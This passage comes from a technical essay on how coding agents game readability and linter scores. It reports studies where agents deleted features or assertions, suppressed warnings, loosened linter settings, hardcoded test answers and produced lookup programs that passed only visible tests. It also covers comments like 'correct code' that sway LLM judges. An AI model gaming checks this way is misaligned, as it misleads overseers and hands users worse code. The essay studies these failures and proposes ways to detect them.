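The supplier offers A and D, and the team takes A because it scores better. A real supplier would have little reason to offer D, but the formula shows how hard the bias can be to see. Half of the offered functions call the library, the same share as in the full set, so someone inspecting the offers would find nothing odd. The bias appears only after the team chooses by score.

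In the cobra effect, the team creates the incentive by adding its metric to the agent's original goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the normal form of the effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the team had ignored or assumed to be constant, and changes it. The contractor who added forty trivial statements to get past a Pylint gate did this, because the gate's designers had not expected anyone to change the number of statements just to pass.

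In the non-causal form, the agent only selects. For example, the contractor might ask a language model for a thousand versions of a module and submit the one with the best score. The team can still use the earlier discount, unless the search has left the tested range, because the discount depends on the score and not on how many versions the contractor threw away. After a normal cobra effect, the discount is wrong at any score, because the team measured the correlation on code that nobody had padded.

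### Whether a code generator counts as an adversary

Campbell's law requires a goal that the agent held before the team chose its metric, such as selling a library. A coding agent that must bring every function below a complexity of 6 usually has no such goal, so it doesn't fit. It does fit the cobra effect, which requires an incentive but no wish to harm the team.

A supplier with something to hide will try to make its code look normal, but an agent that only wants to pass the check has no reason to conceal how it passed. Its shortcuts are often visible to anyone who reads the list of changes.

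The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically while the adversarial effect is defined by the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to prove that the categories are mutually exclusive or complete. It also calls the adversarial category extremely broad. The post largely gives up the first objection, because no single formalism seems to cover Goodhart's law, but still calls for subdivisions. One would separate incentives whose best possible outcome is wrong from those that only push the wrong way locally, such as a tax rate that jumps at a certain income. Another would cover agents with so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than doing the work.

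Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial case as less clear than the others. In later work, he concluded that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. In doing so, he conceded much of the criticism, because "adversarial" then refers to the reason for a failure rather than a separate mechanism.

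A defender of the adversarial category can answer that the reason for a change has measurable consequences. Under the adversarial effect, unlike in an ordinary correlation, the relationship between score and comprehension depends on what the code's author knew about the score. A team can check this by having the same producer write some functions with the score announced and others without. Suppose that functions with a Cognitive Complexity of 5 take readers 80 seconds to understand if the producer didn't know about the score and 95 seconds if it did. The extra 15 seconds show how much the announcement weakened the score as a guide to comprehension. The comparison can't separate a rigged score from an honest edit that happened not to help, so the team still has to look at individual changes.

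### Warnings that disappeared from agents' pull requests

A linter score can rise because somebody fixed the problems or because the linter no longer reports them. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject) in which coding agents refactored Python code. Of the 2,528 files they could compare, 24% had more Pylint messages afterward and 20% had fewer. They picked 100 of the largest reductions, 70 from Pylint and 30 from the security scanner Bandit, and two of them read each change to see why the messages had disappeared. Some changes combined several operations.

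| What made the warnings disappear | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Code deleted | 42 |
| Assertion deleted | 16 |
| Method or file moved elsewhere | 11 |
| Method extracted from a longer one | 5 |
| Assertion replaced by an explicit check | 4 |
| TODO comment deleted | 2 |
| Warning suppressed with a comment | 1 |
| Other changes, such as reformatting or import clean-up | 59 |

Only three of the 140 operations did nothing except silence the tool. Deletion is harder to judge because warnings disappear both when developers remove dead code, which is good practice, and when they remove a feature, which is not. The researchers chose the cases for their size, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common each operation is.

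The assertions show how a score can favour the worse option. Bandit warns about `assert` because Python can be run with assertions turned off. Suppose `shipping_cost` began with `assert weight > 0`. Deleting the line clears the warning, but the reader loses the only statement that weights must be positive. Replacing it with an explicit check also clears the warning and keeps the information, but the check adds a decision, so the cyclomatic complexity is 5, compared with 4 if the line is deleted. A complexity limit therefore gives the agent a reason to delete the assertion rather than replace it.

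Moving code can distort the measurement, whether or not it is done to raise a score. Almukhtar and colleagues compared each file with its earlier version and had to leave out new or deleted files, so a warning that moved with its method into a new file would count as removed from the old one. They note that when a method is moved, its warnings may simply move with it, but they did not report any agent moving code to escape a check.

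These projects also put little pressure on the agents to satisfy Pylint. Of the 239 merged pull requests with usable Pylint results, 129 introduced at least one new Pylint message. The single suppression may therefore be weak evidence about a team whose merge gate depends on the linter.

Human developers also suppress warnings. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of developers' suppressions, while a significant number added technical debt. An agent's suppression rate should therefore be compared with the rate among the team's own developers, not with zero.

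Some suppressions are the right choice. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment that either marks a bug for human review or explains why the pattern is valid. The sign to look for is therefore a rise in unexplained suppressions, particularly of rules that count towards the score.

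### Deleted features

The evidence on deletion is better. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules, such as breaking layering rules or printing to the console from service code, in 25 pull requests on ten open-source projects. Three Claude models each worked on every pull request five times in each of three settings, which gives 125 runs per model and setting. In one setting, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other two, it received the findings of a commercial checker, with or without an additional check for deleted files.

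| Model | Feature removed, agent alone | With findings, no deletion check | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The agents often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it. If every removed violation counts as a success, Fable, working alone, has a success rate of 80% and Sonnet has 72%. If a repair must also keep the feature, the rates are 45% and 47%, which puts Sonnet ahead.

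The agents working alone saw no score, so a visible score can't have caused their deletions. They had been told to fix any problems the change introduced, and deleting the change literally does that. When they were shown findings, deletions rose for Haiku, barely changed for Sonnet and fell for Fable. Only the deletion check reduced deletions for all three.

The checker belongs to Wynter's company, and the same team wrote it and the scoring program, so the repair rates need independent confirmation. The deletions are less open to doubt because they are visible in the final code. Some got past the check even when it was on. One agent emptied a file instead of deleting it, and several satisfied a layering rule in Python by removing a validator (code that checks incoming data) while leaving its file in place.

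These were rule violations rather than readability problems, but an agent can game a readability score in the same way. If it deletes `process_order`, the erosion index of the example program falls from 0.5 to 0. Putting helpers back into their callers can't reveal the deletion, because no helper is left. The signs are that total branches fall without any replacement code, and that the program no longer has a feature in the task description.

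### Loosened settings and edited tests

The evidence that agents loosen a linter's rules is anecdotal. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request in which an agent's build settings failed with a newer version of Go. A later revision updated the linter, cut the set of checks it ran and let the build continue when linting failed. The stated reason was compatibility, and a full fix was planned. Without that explanation, the change would look the same as an attempt to escape the checks. This single case does not show how often agents loosen rules to improve a score.

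Experiments with editable tests give an indirect idea of how often scores are raised without clearer code. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put three coding agents in folders where they could read and change the test cases and the testing script. On 145 clearly specified problems, only Google's Gemini CLI altered the tests before passing them, in 0.7% of its runs. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers directly into its solution in 0.7% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 2.1%.

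On nine other problems, an honest solution usually failed because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the task. Codex hardcoded the expected answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, but the contrast is large. It suggests that a limit honest work can't meet leads to more gaming than a reasonable one. A team that sees many suppressions of a single rule should therefore check whether the rule suits its code.

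### Comments that sway a language model acting as judge

When a language model rates the code, the producer can influence the score with text. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems, removed the comments, and asked several models whether each solution was right. They then changed the solutions without altering their behaviour and asked again. The table shows how often three of the models recognised incorrect Python programs as incorrect.

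| Judge | Original | With the comment "correct code" | With random variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |

Two words made all three judges more willing to accept wrong programs. Random names, which make code harder for people to read, had a similar effect. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 84.7% to 60.5%. Asking the judges to write test cases before answering did not remove these biases.

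The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, but newer work finds the same weakness. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) changed only the prompt around the code, adding cues such as a claim of authority or irrelevant material. Each judge chose between two candidates, and accuracy rose when a cue favoured the better one and fell, sometimes sharply, when it favoured the worse one. With irrelevant material in the prompt, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

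Both experiments tested judgements of correctness, which comments shouldn't affect. It is harder to test how far such cues shift readability ratings, because a good comment does help the reader. A team can isolate the effect of the cues by rating each function again after deleting only the comments that praise the code or describe its quality, such as "clean, well-structured implementation". These comments don't explain what the code does, so the rating should stay the same. For comparisons between two versions, Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the judgement with the order swapped.

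A change's description can mislead in the same way. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), some agents' descriptions claim changes that the code doesn't contain, and the 1.7% of pull requests with a serious mismatch took 3.5 times as long to merge. The mismatches may be plain errors, but a judge that reads the description along with the code could give credit for a simplification that never happened. Showing the judge only the code is safer.

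### Recomputing the score

Most of these shortcuts leave the code as it was and change what the tool counts. The team can therefore detect them by scoring the agent's code again under the original conditions. Suppose that a project has 400 statements and 60 Pylint warnings before the agent starts, and that its Pylint score rises from 8.5 to 9.75:

| How the team scores the agent's code | Statements | Warnings | Score |
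|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 360 | 9 | 9.75 |
| Ignoring suppression comments | 360 | 27 | 9.25 |
| Also with the original rule settings | 360 | 45 | 8.75 |
| Also including code moved out of the measured folder | 400 | 54 | 8.65 |

This leaves 0.15 points of the reported 1.25-point gain. Each step shows how much one shortcut contributed, and here suppressions and looser settings account for 0.5 points each. The method doesn't catch deleted features or trivial padding, because both change the code itself. The team can look for deleted features by comparing the program with its task description, and for padding by checking for a jump in the number of statements.

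### Scores that the agent can read or change

A linter's score depends on the code and on the linter's settings. If only the team can change the settings, an agent has to change the code to raise the score, and the change may or may not help readers. If the agent can edit the settings too, it can raise the score without changing the code. The settings are then the kind of overlooked cause that Manheim and Garrabrant describe in the normal cobra effect. Wynter made the rule files read-only for this reason, so her experiment couldn't measure how often the agents would have edited them.

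Whether to give an agent read access is harder to decide, because an agent can do much more with a score it can see. In Wynter's experiment on architecture rules, Sonnet repaired the violation in 19 of 45 runs without the checker's findings and in 41 of 45 with them. But an agent may also fix only what it is shown. In one pull request, four calls to a function needed correcting, and the checker reported only one. Without the findings, Haiku corrected all four calls in every run. With them, it corrected only the reported call in four of five runs, and the checker then reported nothing more.

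In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, as an employer might by not telling employees which metrics it uses to evaluate them. He expects this to work, at best, against adversaries that are not superintelligent. His only other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, and he stresses that this is not a good plan. It would be a poor plan for readability because minimizing line count produces the one-line functions seen in the extremal effect.

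Secrecy can also fail because the formulas for the common scores are public, so an agent can guess that somebody is counting branches. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases per problem without telling the agents, and found that this added little to the other ways of detecting cheating. In three cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly chosen.

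Auditing an agent with independent measures it doesn't see is a workable compromise. Chapados and colleagues withheld measures of the code's length, its repetitiveness and how much of it the hidden tests ran. On SlopCodeBench, length and repetitiveness mostly improved along with the erosion index, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely satisfied the complexity report. On Commit0, the report had no detectable effect on hidden-test coverage. For two of the four models, a language model also read the record of every run to look for tampering with the grading, but such an audit can only find tampering that appears in the record.

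A hidden measure becomes less reliable with use. If a team rejects an agent's work because of the measure and explains why, the agent can learn what is being measured. If the team gives no reason but keeps only the versions that score well, it is still selecting on the measure, and the score's errors accumulate as they would with any other proxy. The team therefore learns most from a hidden measure that it uses rarely and replaces from time to time.

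## Judging which effect dominates as optimization pressure rises

A small team's complexity limit and a training run with thousands of updates both put pressure on a readability score, but they tend to make it fail in different ways. The difference depends partly on how many versions of the code somebody scores before accepting one, and partly on who deals with the consequences of a bad edit.

### A ladder of pressure

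The table lists six ways to optimize a score, starting with the oldest. The pressure rises from row to row, except for automated search, which predates language models. The counts are rough estimates.

| Rung | Versions scored per accepted change | Who pays for an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Human team with a target | 1 to 3 | The developer who makes it and the colleagues who review and maintain it |
| Automated search over refactorings | Hundreds to thousands | A computer during the search, then the engineers who inherit the design |
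| One prompt asking for readable code | 1 | Almost nobody until someone has to read the code |
| Best of n outputs | n, often 10 to 1,000 | Whoever pays for the samples, then the readers |
| Agent looping on a score | 2 to 20 | Whoever pays for the tokens, then the readers |
| Training on the score | Thousands over a run | The model's developer once, then everyone who reads its code |

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) gives some support to the estimate for agents. One agent spent eight days proposing changes to another agent's code, and the system accepted seven of the 99 proposals, about one in 14.

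Optimization pressure depends on more than the number of versions tried, because an agent builds each version on the one before. If a team draws 200 independent versions of a function and keeps the best, that version's expected score is 2.75 standard deviations above average. An agent could instead use 200 versions in 100 rounds, trying two small edits per round and keeping the better one. If the effect of an edit on the score has a standard deviation of 0.2, each round gains 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.11 on average, and 100 rounds gain about 11 standard deviations. In practice, the agent would run out of useful edits long before that, but it can still leave the range of ordinary code with a number of versions that keeps the sampling team well inside it.

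The effect of training compounds in a similar way. After 100 updates, the model shows the score-raising habit from the earlier example as often as a team would find it by drawing about 490 versions per task from the original model.

### Human teams

Developers can game a readability score at any time, but doing so takes effort. Someone who splits `process_order` to get below a limit has to choose where to cut, pass values between the pieces and get the tests to pass again. A reviewer who finds `helper2` in the result can reject it, and the author may have to debug it later. Most people will therefore stop as soon as they are below the limit, after one or two attempts. These restraints weaken when reviewers look only at the score, or when the person who edits the code will never read it again, as with the contractor who padded a module.

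*Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* distinguishes gaming a metric from honestly pursuing it so far that it harms the goal, and is mainly about targets that developers set for themselves. A developer who believes that shorter functions are always better may keep splitting them even with no limit to meet and no manager watching. A second metric can catch this, but it can also leave a team stuck with code that is far from its best, rejecting some changes because they would hurt the first metric and others because they would hurt the second. The essay's only remedy is good engineering judgement, which it says doesn't scale.

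### Refactoring by automated search

Long before language models, researchers built tools that treat refactoring as a search problem. They try many sequences of standard changes, such as moving a method to another class, and keep the one that scores best on a fitness function built from metrics. The two restraints on a human team, fatigue and having to read the resulting code, don't apply to these tools.

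In *Search-based Refactoring*, Simons, Singer and White (2015) checked whether engineers agreed with the metrics. They reviewed 23 papers in this field and counted 118 different metrics, only a handful of which appeared in more than one paper. They also report an earlier study in which an expert judged that metric-driven refactoring of Apache Ant, a build tool, did not improve its design.

Their own survey drew 49 usable responses from professional software engineers. Each engineer saw one of ten class diagrams, for a cash machine or a cruise booking system, and rated how understandable, reusable and flexible the design was on a seven-point scale. The researchers correlated the ratings with five metrics, including the number of classes, the number of methods and the coupling between classes. None of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was −0.27, between coupling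 and understandability.

The engineers' explanations suggest why. In 22 responses on understandability, they wrote that they needed more than the diagram, such as the program's behaviour, its requirements or the reasons for the design. Another 13 mentioned unclear or wrong responsibilities, which a count of methods cannot detect. Simons and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the loop may be the only way to refactor software helpfully.

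The survey is weaker evidence against metrics than it sounds. With 49 responses, a correlation of −0.27 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.51 to 0.01, which includes −0.29, the pooled correlation between Cognitive Complexity and readers' ratings. Coupling may therefore predict opinions about as poorly as Cognitive Complexity does. The engineers also judged diagrams instead of code.

A year later, Ouni and co-authors (2016) reported a better result. Their search optimized several criteria at once, and ten software engineers at an industrial partner evaluated its proposals for a large project. The refactorings kept the design coherent and required an acceptable amount of change. This is probably because the method reused knowledge from refactorings that developers had applied in similar situations, which would keep the search close to changes people already make. This acts as the regularization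 described for the extremal effect.

Language models have since taken over much of this work. In *RefAgent*, Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh (2025) criticize search-based tools for often changing a design radically and for being unable to guarantee that the program still behaves as before. In their system, one agent plans the refactoring of a Java class from its code and metrics, and others write, compile and test the new version. The system makes up to 20 attempts to fix compilation errors and another 20 to fix failing tests. On eight projects, it removed a median of 52.5% of code smells and improved quality attributes such as reusability by a median of 8.6%.

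They calculated those attributes with QMOOD, a set of 11 metrics. Simons and colleagues had tested three of them and found correlations between −0.03 and −0.20 with engineers' opinions of reusability. A weighted combination may do better than its parts, but the 8.6% gain doesn't show that an engineer would find the classes easier to reuse. The system also puts less pressure on the metrics than its 40 attempts suggest, because the agents use those attempts to make the code compile and pass its tests.

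### Measuring over-optimization

Nobody has raised the pressure on a readability score step by step and timed readers at each step. The closest experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is about chat assistants. It studied reward models, which are language models that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimized against them, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

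They measured pressure as a distance, d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original. For the best of n, this depends only on n:

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward R, which starts at zero, followed one curve for each method:

best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

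α measures how much true reward a little optimization pressure adds, and β measures how quickly the returns decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n sampling at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

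With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, choosing the best of n gives these results:

| Versions tried | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The decline is slow because d grows with the square root of a logarithm. A team that went from 150 versions to 1,000 would do almost seven times the generation work for a slightly worse result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to 60,000. A successful prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

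The researchers warn against using d, the distance from the original model, to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than sampling does for the same improvement, so equal values of d are not comparable between the two. When they plotted true reward against the proxy's score, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak true reward. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimization. Using a larger model to write the answers did not increase it. A penalty for moving away from the original model brought no measurable benefit beyond stopping early, although the researchers think this result may depend on their settings.

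"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" relates its reward curves to the four Goodhart effects. It attributes the shortfall in the α term to the regressional effect. If that were the only effect and the errors were normally distributed, true reward would keep rising with the proxy's score. But true reward fell, and the paper attributes that fall and the β term mainly to the extremal effect. Adversarial effects were not expected, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

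It is harder to tell at what pressure the causal effect takes over, which is the question that matters most for an agent that edits code. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives an example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model that learns to favour length then selects longer answers that are no better. The paper says this should look like the regressional effect in its data, so its curves can't show when the causal effect starts to dominate.

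The formula for reinforcement learning also implies that developers can raise the true reward by having people judge the model's new answers and training a new reward model on those judgements. Over k such rounds, the gain is β × d × ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, training stopped at the peak yields 1.36, and splitting the same distance into four rounds would add 1.88. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Retraining also reduces only the loss that comes from β. A team that trains on a learned readability score could do the equivalent by asking readers about the model's latest code and refitting the score.

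### When very large errors decide the outcome

Whether more optimization pressure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modeled the measure as the goal plus an independent error and proved results for the options with the highest measure. If the error is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among these options fades as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal eventually stops improving and further selection is useless. If the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, the goal first improves and then falls back to where it was without any selection.

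An example shows the same pattern for readability. The first results column in this table repeats the earlier calculation for a correlation of 0.3. In the other two, one version in 1,000 has a hugely inflated score, as a function written on a single line can under the Maintainability Index, and that version scores highest whenever it appears.

| Versions tried | Normal errors | Inflated versions are average to read | Inflated versions are one standard deviation worse |
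|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The figures are expected gains in comprehension, in standard deviations. A batch of ten rarely contains an inflated version, so the team sees no problem, but a batch of 10,000 almost always contains one, and the team picks it. A correlation measured on 50 ordinary snippets would probably look the same in all three cases, because the sample would contain no inflated version.

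El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for errors with heavy tails, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation between measure and goal. That minimum is 48% at r = 0.9 and 14% at r = 0.99. A team that picks the best of 100 versions keeps the top 1%, and needs a correlation of at least 0.99995 to do so safely. Below about 0.71, the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection is safe under the rule, and the pooled correlations for readability scores are all below that. The rule assumes small errors, so it doesn't strictly apply to such weak scores, but a team still can't rely on the correlation and has to look for the large errors directly.

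These theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is unrealistic for code. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed, the dependence changes little. If comprehension has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, each extra point of score brings 0.67 points of comprehension when the two are independent and 0.63 when their covariance is 0.2. The paper calls this case benign because the goal keeps improving even though the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches zero.

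When the error was heavy-tailed and tended to be largest where the goal was low, the goal fell to its minimum. The last column of the readability example works this way because one-line functions are hard to read and also have the most inflated scores. In the constructed case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the goal fell faster when the error's tail was lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the theorems for independent errors. How the errors relate to the goal can therefore matter as much as how large they get.

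It's not known which case applies to readability scores. Every common score has a best possible value, so its errors cannot be arbitrarily large, as they can under a power law. But as the example shows, a large error within those limits is enough to determine which code a search selects.

### Coding agents under rising pressure

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) tracks what happens as agents keep optimizing code for speed, and an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In each of 43 tasks, an agent had to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. As it worked, the agent saw how much faster the program ran in isolation. The researchers also measured whether a full training workload ran faster with the new program, but did not show the agent this result. Three models from late 2025 each worked for 100 steps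 per task.

The share of proxy-only gains, which improved the visible speed but not speed on the real workload, rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select tricks, such as code specialized to a narrow range of inputs.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. The paper describes the two percentages once as the share of proxy-only gains and once as the gap between two success rates, and elsewhere it gives an overall share of 73.8% for the same tasks. Its definition of proxy-only gains also includes some legitimate optimizations. If a small program accounts for 1% of a workload's running time, making it twice as fast speeds up the workload by only about 0.5%, which can easily disappear in measurement noise. The study concerns program performance rather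 than readability, so a team that optimizes a readability score might see a slower or faster rise.

The researchers also tried asking the agent to review its own progress for signs of such tricks. In two of the four settings, this lowered the share from 78.5% to about 60%. On a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems, it did not consistently help, and in one setting the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

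In *SpecBench*, agents built 30 larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. They could see the tests of individual features, but the tests that combined features were hidden. All the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and more search steps did not close the gap between their visible and hidden scores. On one task, a search first found a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found a program that looked up stored answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because it scored higher on the visible tests. The table of inflated versions shows the same mechanism, in which a search selects a rare candidate with an enormous error as soon as it finds one.

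### The ordering as a hypothesis

The dominant effect can mean the one that contributes most to the score's overstatement of the improvement, or the one that determines what more pressure will do to readers. Suppose that an agent improves a score by 2 standard deviations, that the score's correlation with comprehension is 0.3 in ordinary code, and that the agent's edits deliver 28% of the predicted benefit. Comprehension then improves by 2 × 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.17 standard deviations. Of the missing 1.83, the regressional effect accounts for 1.4 and the causal effect for 0.43. The regressional effect will often be the largest contributor to the overstatement at any pressure, because the common scores are weak predictors. But with well-behaved errors, it never makes the next round of selection harmful, so a team deciding whether to continue needs to know which effect is dominant in the second sense.

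The regressional effect probably dominates at low optimization pressure, when someone picks among a few finished versions of the code and discounting the score is enough to correct it.

The causal effect likely dominates when an agent edits code to satisfy a score. This depends more on the kind of pressure than on the amount, because a single edit can improve the score without making the code easier to understand. The inlining audit in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* is the best evidence for this. The agent seldom needs many attempts, because splitting a function almost always satisfies the metric.

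When a model is trained on a readability metric, the extremal effect is the most likely to dominate. Selecting among samples from a fixed model moves slowly away from ordinary code, since ten times as many samples add at most 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, whereas the effects of training compound. Rewarding only clean code has produced empty programs, which are far outside the range of code that readers have tested.

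The adversarial effect depends less on optimization pressure than on what the code's producer can do and is allowed to change. For example, an agent with write access to the linter's settings can raise a score by editing them on its first attempt, which an agent with read-only access could not do even after a thousand attempts.

### Evidence against the ordering

Srikanth and colleagues found that more optimization led to less reward hacking, which here means improving the visible measure without the real one. Their system rewrote a research agent's code and kept a new version only if it did better on the selection tasks, which were scored on held-out data that the agent being rewritten never saw. They then tested the agents on a different kind of task, optimizing programs for graphics processors. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for the last, compared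 with 39% for a similar agent that people had developed over two years.

This probably doesn't contradict the study in which proxy-only gains more than doubled. There, the search kept whatever did best on the visible measure, so tricks helped. In the self-improvement run, a trick that worked only on the visible measure brought no gain on the hidden scores. The important factor is therefore how much pressure falls on a measure that the producer can see. For readability, this favours choosing between agent setups by timing readers on the code they produce, even if each agent works with a visible score. The same company, Weco AI, ran all three studies and develops such agents, so independent replication would help.

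A second problem is that a model's ability can matter more than the pressure on it. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference solution or called it directly. Since it rarely produced a correct program, the cheating versions were often the only ones in a group with a positive reward, and training reinforced them strongly. Switching to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model mostly solved this. That model still took a milder shortcut, combining only the simple operations and leaving the difficult ones untouched, until the developers stopped rewarding such answers.

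The pattern fits the quality rewards discussed earlier, where the weakest models lost the most correctness, and *SpecBench*, where weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test results. It complicates the claim that adversarial effects grow with capability. A weak model may take a crude shortcut because it can't solve the task honestly, while a strong one needs shortcuts less but can find subtler ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect that sufficiently capable models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that the curves in their paper might then no longer hold.

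The extremal effect can also appear before any training, since an agent could write the two-line version of `late_fees` in a single edit. It can come first if the score's formula has an accessible weak spot. A human team with a strict limit can produce the causal effect even at the lowest pressure on the ladder by editing code to satisfy the score, although effort and reviewers usually keep the effect small. The order is therefore best used as a guide to what to check first on each rung.

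| Rung | Likely effect | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team with a target | Regressional if the team only ranks functions, causal if it enforces a limit | Many functions just below the limit | Use the limit to start a review instead of blocking the change |
| Automated search | Causal and extremal | Metrics improve but engineers see no improvement | Limit the number of changes and let engineers choose among proposals |
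| One prompt | Regressional, or causal if the prompt names a limit | More small helpers than without the prompt | Compare the code with and without the instruction |
| Best of n | Regressional, then extremal if the score has large errors | The winner scores far better than the runner-up | Discount the gain, cap the score and read the winner |
| Agent loop | Causal | The gain disappears after inlining | Time readers on the most common edit |
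| Training | Extremal | Programs get much shorter or leave the tested range | Stop early and test the new code on readers between rounds |
| Any rung with access to settings or tests | Adversarial | The score worsens when the team recomputes it under the original settings | Remove the access |

When a team chooses the highest-scoring of n versions of a function, an unusually large lead over the second best is a sign that the score may be wrong. Among 1,000 versions with normally distributed scores, the top score is on average only about 0.3 standard deviations above the second. If the lead is 3 standard deviations, the team has probably found either an exceptional function or an error in the score, and somebody has to read the function to find out which.
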